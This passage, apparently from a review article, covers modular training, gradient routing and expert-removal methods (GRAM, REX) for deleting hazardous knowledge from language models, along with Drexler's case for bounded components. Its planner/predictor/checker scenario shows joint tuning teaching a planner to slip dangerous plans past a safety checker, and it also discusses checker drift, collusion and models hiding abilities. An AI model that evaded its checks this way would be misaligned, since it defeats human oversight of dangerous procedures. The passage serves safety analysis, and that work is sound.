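GRAM's main rivals were separately filtered models and LoRA. LoRA freezes a finished network and trains small additions to its weights, called adapters. Here, Roland and colleagues first trained a network on general text alone and then gave each sensitive domain its own adapter. They also tested MaxEnt, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In the experiment with stories, each model had 26 million parameters and four removable topics, such as alien encounters:

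| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The ratio of 0.77 for a removed topic is about the same as the score of a model that had never seen the topic. Both are high because all the stories use similar language. DEMix did badly because its experts are equal in size and only one runs at a time, so each topic's expert had to learn basic language from a small share of the stories. GRAM's core always runs, so its modules can build on it.

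Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the compute of a single training run, GRAM and LoRA performed about as well as five separately filtered models, both on the removed domains and on the rest. Relearning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed, but GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did.

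They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models still do better on the removed topics in absolute terms. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and matching 40 percent of a very large training run can take more knowledge than matching 60 percent of a small one.

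The results at the two largest sizes come from single runs. At the largest size, 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, probably because of how its gradients were combined. Large-scale training adds up the gradients from several small batches before it changes the parameters. If the batches cover different domains, gradients from general text can get mixed into the virology module's total. The researchers kept these totals separate for GRAM at 5 billion parameters but not at the smaller sizes. In a test with 200 million parameters, keeping the totals separate raised GRAM's ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed domains at about 0.7.

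### Combined modules and missing labels

LoRA did as well as GRAM in the main comparison, but Roland and colleagues found two situations in which GRAM did better, the first of which was combining domains. Although GRAM never trained with all four modules on at once, turning them all on left virology performance as good as with the virology module alone. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every category, and Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for the difference. Four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations, and filtering would require a separate training run for each, but this test compared only one module with all four.

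The second was missing labels, tested by removing the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM ran the core and all the modules on this text and updated them all, so each module could still learn its own subject. With every module off, the compute ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

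This agrees with the earlier evidence for absorption, although Roland and colleagues did not test the mechanism itself. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, such as a virology paper with unfamiliar vocabulary. The virology module may absorb these texts least well.

The results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, so GRAM's training method seems to matter more than the shape of its modules. They caution that GRAM's two advantages come from isolated experiments and may not hold in other settings. They also leave open whether subjects such as biology and virology are so entangled that even perfect filtering could not remove one without badly damaging the other.

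Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, remains unsolved for GRAM. It could strengthen or undo the separation between modules, and FlexOlmo has shown that a method can keep modules apart in pretraining and fail in post-training. All of GRAM's results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

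### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model and try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts that can be deleted. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. In each layer, it finds the eight experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text, by the widest margin. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals.
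2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text updates only the new ones. General text runs without the new experts and updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
3. It deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what is left.
4. It puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model, and deletes them again to make the public version.

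Jin and colleagues tested three open models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. The scores for biology, in percent, were:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, rest treated with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
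| New experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| After fine-tuning, new experts deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU without REX, after the same fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Deletion alone had much less effect than the final scores suggest, leaving between 65 and 84 percent of the original score above guessing. In Qwen3.5, the old parameters could answer most of the questions without the new experts, but putting the new experts back after the RMU treatment restored almost the full score. REX therefore seems to have copied the knowledge at least as much as it moved it, leaving much of it in both the old parameters and the new experts.

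In Intern-S2, the new experts held knowledge specific to biology. Deleting them lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9 percent. With gradient masking but without the other parts of the relocation step, the biology score was 68.4 percent. Masking controls where new knowledge is stored, but it does not remove knowledge already stored in the old experts.

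The new experts helped most during the later fine-tuning, which used 250 million tokens of instruction data without the life-science portions. Qwen3.5 scored 42.8 percent when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it with the new experts and then deleted them, compared with 63.0 percent when they fine-tuned the reduced model without the new experts. This fits their explanation that updates related to the hazardous subject went mainly to the new experts and were removed with them. On the cybersecurity questions, the three public models ended with scores between 27.3 and 34.0 percent, compared with 50.8 to 58.9 percent for the originals.

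Still, every model regained some biology knowledge. Intern-S2 regained the most, with its score rising from 29.6 to 55.0 percent. The models underwent ordinary fine-tuning, not a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge, so these results are weaker evidence about resistance to relearning than those for SGTM and GRAM. The fine-tuning also included no reinforcement learning, which required changes to the common layers when Morrison and colleagues used it in BAR.

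REX also removed knowledge unintentionally. Before fine-tuning, the biology version of Qwen3.5 scored 77.2 percent on the MMLU exam, down from 82.4. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the decline but only 15 percent of the questions. Intern-S2 scored 68.2 percent on those subjects after REX, compared with 85.8 percent after RMU alone.

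## What this means for keeping AI components narrow

Some plans for making AI safe depend on boundaries between modules. The maker of the laboratory assistant, for example, might tell a regulator that the public version can't help with pathogens because it has no biology part. Arguments like this rest on one or more of four claims:

| Claim about a component | Test that would support it | How joint training can undermine it |
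|---|---|---|
| It lacks a certain ability | Isolation test: run it alone and try hard to bring out the ability | It learns what developers meant another component to learn |
| Developers can remove it, and its ability with it | Removal test for the ability, isolation test for the remaining parts | Other parts learn the same thing or come to depend on it |
| Developers can test it alone | Isolation test, compared with its behavior in the complete system | It adapts to its partners and behaves differently without them |
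| People can read the signals it exchanges | Isolation test of the receiving component, using signals that people wrote | Signals change their meaning or carry extra information |

The usage test supports none of these claims by itself, because a component that never processes biology in practice may still be able to.

Developers also have to test readable signals for concept leakage. Even if the receiving component works well with signals that people wrote, the original signals may still carry hidden information.

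### The case for building from bounded parts

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could consist of many services with limited tasks instead of one general agent. Developers could control what crosses each service's boundaries, such as its training data, inputs and computing power, without having to understand what happens inside it.

One of Drexler's arguments is that a component can't pass on information it never had. This holds even if nobody can read the signals between components. A module that has only processed street maps can't send out the genome of a virus. But joint training changes what information a component has. Once the parts of the laboratory assistant train together on biology questions, the language part has learned from biology data too.

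Drexler also expected optimization to keep components narrow. Abilities that a task doesn't need use up computing power, so a developer who tries to save it will get a translation system that can't plan a route for a car. Béna and Goodman's experiments partly support this. Their modules divided the work when each was too small to do all of it, but larger modules duplicated work. A shared loss also rewards an ability in any component where it improves the final answer, even if the designer wanted it somewhere else.

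Drexler acknowledged that end-to-end training might produce broad systems whose functions nobody could identify, separate or test. He still expected developers to combine focused components, because these would learn their tasks more thoroughly. For instance, a driving system trained only on roads will seldom encounter children chasing balls, but a model of human behavior could learn about this from playgrounds.

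In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler conceded that language models had weakened part of the argument by combining broad functions in a single system. He added that general abilities can support focused roles, since developers can adapt one model to translation, programming or medical questions. That is a reason to expect components to have narrow tasks, but not narrow abilities.

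*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) makes a related case on behalf of the authors' research organization, Ought. It distinguishes systems that developers train on final results from systems built from steps that people understand and can supervise. A system of the second kind might review medical studies by searching for papers, checking whether each was a randomized trial, judging its risk of bias and then combining the results. People could trust its conclusion because they trust the steps, even if nobody will know the right answer for years.

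Their example of the opposite approach is MuZero, a game-playing program with three networks. One turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how an action changes that state, and the third predicts the value of a state and the next move. Although the second network resembles a model of the world, all three train together, so its states only have to be useful for choosing good moves and need not describe the game in a way a person would recognise. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect the same to happen to any carefully divided system that developers then tune on a global measure, because such tuning "messes with the meaning of the components".

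Two of the developers of gradient routing propose a less demanding approach in their research agenda, *Selective modularity* (2025). They would leave most of a network unstructured and separate only the parts that matter for safety. One goal is a physics research assistant without knowledge of human society, cybersecurity or its own implementation. Filtering could hardly achieve this, because information about people runs through almost all text. They hope that labeling a few central concepts would let absorption draw related knowledge into the same removable module. They also propose disabling different modules in each agent on a team, which would limit the information the agents could share.

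The agenda also suggests how to test whether an ability is really absent. A model might produce harmful output on some input that developers have not tested. Suppose that whenever such an input exists, a small change to the model's parameters would make it produce harmful output on an input developers can test. Developers can then search for that change by fine-tuning the model on a little harmful data. If a thorough search finds no such change, then under this assumption no untested input produces harmful output either.

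This reasoning can fail in two ways. Fine-tuning may teach the model an ability it didn't have, which would raise a false alarm. The assumption about nearby parameters may also be wrong, and the agenda notes that people can construct models that violate it. Relearning tests like those on GRAM and selective gradient masking are therefore useful evidence that an ability is absent, but they can't prove it.

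A capable model might also work out missing knowledge from its prompt or from documents it finds. According to the agenda, having to do so makes harmful work slower and easier to monitor. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a 2025 essay, adds that developers could partly disable a module and see how the model's behavior changes. If a model did better on dangerous tasks without its knowledge of how developers evaluate it, it might have been hiding its abilities.

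### Whether competition will favor joint training

The main objection to keeping components narrow is that joint training gives better results, so companies that insist on boundaries between components will fall behind. Stuhlmüller and Byun largely accept the premise, writing that developers could almost always improve a system on any one measure by training it end to end, and that end-to-end systems outperformed structured ones in vision and language. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) surveys a similar shift in AI agents, from pipelines that developers assemble to models that learn planning and tool use themselves.

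Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a system built from understandable steps could protect its own structure. One component would evaluate every proposed change and reject those that blur the components' roles. In a comment on their essay, Ivan Vendrov asks why the people maintaining such a system would add this check when they are under strong pressure to optimize for results.

Research on how to reward a model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns what the reward measures, and a model trained on scored steps can still mix all its abilities in the same parameters. OpenAI reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that rewarding individual steps gave significantly better answers to mathematics problems than rewarding only the final result. A newer theorem, summarized by the research institute IAIFI, shows that learning from outcomes is statistically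 no harder than learning from scored steps. Any advantage of scored steps must therefore come from the training algorithms, and better algorithms could remove it. Some advantage remains for now. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a small model averaged 48.0 percent when a separate verifier also rewarded its intermediate steps, compared with 45.0 percent when training rewarded only outcomes.

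Evidence on training several agents is more relevant, and not all of it favors joint training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents. The Kimi Team deliberately avoided end-to-end training by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator. The final answer can be right even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well, so a shared reward is a poor signal of which ones should change. On broad searches, the system scored 79.0 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for a single agent. The team does not report a comparison with a jointly trained version.

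The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes freezing the subagents as the cheapest and most common approach. Joint training improves all the agents but is unstable without extra corrections. Commercial pressure can therefore favor keeping boundaries between agents, at least until someone finds a better way to assign credit.

The Kimi Team also found a case where joint training clearly helped. With fixed amounts of text and images, a model trained on both from the start did better on all six measures than one that got its images only in the last fifth of training. Later reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a text exam, from 84.7 to 86.4 percent. A company that separated text from images would evidently give up real performance, and it would need a strong safety reason to do so.

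Vendrov suggests that reuse could give separate parts a commercial advantage. A company building a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could buy a general vision network and a general movement network that describe objects in the same format. The second option may be much cheaper because many customers share the training costs. It works only if the format stays the same, so each customer has a financial reason not to tune the parts together. BAR offers a similar saving, since a developer can replace one expert without retraining the others.

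Regulation could change the incentives too. The selective modularity agenda suggests making AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Insurers could then charge less for models with dangerous abilities removed, and the savings might offset a small loss of performance like EMO's.

### A planner, a predictor and a checker

Suppose a company builds a system to plan chemical procedures for a robotic laboratory. A planner writes each procedure, a predictor estimates the probability of a toxic release, and a checker reads both and approves or blocks the procedure. A safety team tests the components separately. The planner writes clear procedures but can't judge toxicity. The predictor's estimates match laboratory measurements. The checker blocks 98 percent of the dangerous procedures in a test set, so the team approves all three components.

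The company then tunes the components together in a simulator. The system earns a reward whenever the checker approves a plan and the plan yields the right product. The simulator doesn't model toxic fumes, so a dangerous plan earns as much as a safe one. Training can now raise the reward in several ways:

- The predictor's estimates fall, because low estimates lead to more approvals.
- The checker becomes more lenient, for the same reason.
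- The planner learns which features of a plan lead to low estimates, and in doing so may learn some toxicology.

The old approvals don't cover the current product, because it no longer contains the parameters that the safety team tested. The finding that the planner can't judge toxicity may now be false, even if its plans look the same as before. None of this requires a component to have a goal of deceiving anyone.

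Freezing the checker seems to solve the problem, but its performance also depends on what it receives. Let P(k) be the share of dangerous plans that are of kind k, and r(k) the share of that kind that the checker blocks. Then

share of dangerous plans blocked = Σₖ P(k) r(k)

Suppose the checker blocks 99 percent of ordinary dangerous plans but only 50 percent of unusual ones. If 2 percent of the dangerous plans are unusual, it blocks 98 percent of them overall (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50). Training rewards the planner for writing unusual dangerous plans because they get through more often. If their share grows to 40 percent, the same checker blocks 79 percent overall (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.50).

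The checker's parameters haven't changed, so it would still score 98 percent on the old test set. To find the problem, the safety team has to test it on new plans from the tuned planner, using laboratory measurements to show which are dangerous. If the company also tuned the predictor, the checker might do worse than 79 percent, because the predictor's estimates would no longer mean the same thing.

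Developers train checkers together with the models they check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes methods that train a model to solve problems and verify solutions in the same training step. The survey of multi-agent training warns that when a checker comes from the same model family as the system it judges, the two can drift together until the checker's scores carry no information. One of the few remedies it reports is to train the checker against something outside both models, such as software that verifies formal proofs.

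This drift also weakens Drexler's case for independent checks. Drexler argued that AI systems are unlikely to collude if there are many of them, with different histories and opposing objectives. Tuning a planner and its checker on one reward gives them a common history and objective.

A checker with fixed rules can't drift, but it catches only what its rules cover. The separate verifier that raised the average score to 48.0 percent did slightly worse than a language-model judge on a visual math test. Its visual rules checked details such as where a cropped image came from, but not whether the model had understood the picture.

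### Why an expert is not a narrow system

A planner and a checker can at least be separate models, but an expert in a mixture-of-experts model can't process or generate text without the embeddings, attention layers and other shared parts, which learn from every subject.

The size of these common parts can be estimated for Kimi K2.5, whose language model has 1,040 billion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Each expert layer selects 8 of 384 experts, or one in 48. If R is the number of parameters in the routed experts and C the number in everything else, both in billions, then

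R + C = 1,040 and R/48 + C = 32

This gives about 1,029 billion parameters for R and 11 billion for C, assuming that every token uses all the common parameters. The common parameters are only 1 percent of the model but about a third of the parameters that process each token. They also outnumber the parameters in the entire public model that FlexOlmo started from.

The size of the shared parts shows that they have room for a great deal of general ability, but it doesn't show that they hold knowledge of any particular subject. In DEMix, though, the shared parts probably held some of what the model learned from medical papers.

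Drexler's argument about missing information doesn't apply to experts either. By the time a token reaches an expert in a middle layer, attention may have added information from anywhere in the preceding text. A developer can control what data a whole model learns from and receives, but has much less control over what reaches a single expert. Even a group of experts that works without the others, as in EMO, needs the parts of the model that all experts share.

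### Narrow knowledge and narrow goals

A component can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. Drexler's example is machine translation, which benefits from knowledge of sport, law and human motives, although the system's only task is to translate text. Limiting the system's knowledge would make its translations worse without narrowing its task.

Conversely, a trading system might know little outside finance and still cause damage if its only objective is to increase the balance of an account. Drexler describes a system with this objective and internet access that could profit from falling share prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. It would need some knowledge and access to do that, so limiting both could prevent the worst outcomes, but would not change its objective.

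Nearly all the evidence on specialization in language models concerns what they can predict or which questions they can answer. If deleting a module makes a model worse at virology, we learn nothing about what the model will try to do with its remaining abilities. The distinction between what a model can do and what it tries to do is especially important for language models because, as Drexler points out in his update, the same model can pursue a limited task or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on the prompt.

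Gradient routing might also separate behaviors, as it did for Cloud and colleagues' agent in a small grid. The selective modularity agenda proposes training a language model to cheat on its reward, confining that tendency to one part of the network, and then deleting that part. It suggests this as a project for others and states that it lacks a precise way to distinguish an ability from a tendency to use it. To support a claim about goals, developers would have to observe what the system does in many situations, including some where the unwanted behavior would earn a higher reward.

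### What developers can hold fixed

Developers can combine several measures, each of which protects something different:

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a component | Its response to any given input | Which inputs it gets, and whether other parts copy its abilities | It can't improve or adapt to new tasks |
| Fix the signals between components | The signals' meaning, if training also enforces it | What each component knows | Lower accuracy if the permitted signals leave out something useful |
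| Restrict which experts an input may use | The ability of a group of experts to work alone | What attention, embeddings and shared experts learn | Slightly lower scores for the complete model, and sometimes labels |
| Restrict which parameters a topic may update | The ability to remove most of a topic | Related knowledge, unlabelled text and later training | Labels, usually training from scratch, and some general performance |
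| Retest after every joint update | Nothing directly, but it can reveal that a claim has stopped being true | Problems the tests don't cover | Time and new test data for each update |

The right choice depends on what the maker wants to claim. To sell the laboratory assistant without its biology, the maker needs to restrict updates from the start of training, then delete the biology part and try to retrain what remains. Freezing the other parts after joint training would preserve any biology they had learned. To keep a checker reliable, the maker should train it separately, freeze it and retest it whenever the planner or predictor changes. If the maker wants people to be able to correct the signals between components, it also has to train or test the receiving component with corrected signals.

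An approval should list the exact version of a component and of every component that supplies its inputs. Two versions each of a planner, a predictor and a checker can be combined into eight systems, and a test of one doesn't cover the other seven. Tests also become less useful if a company keeps adjusting its components until they pass the same 500 cases, because this selects for systems that do well on those particular cases. The safety team therefore needs some cases that nobody has used to choose between versions.
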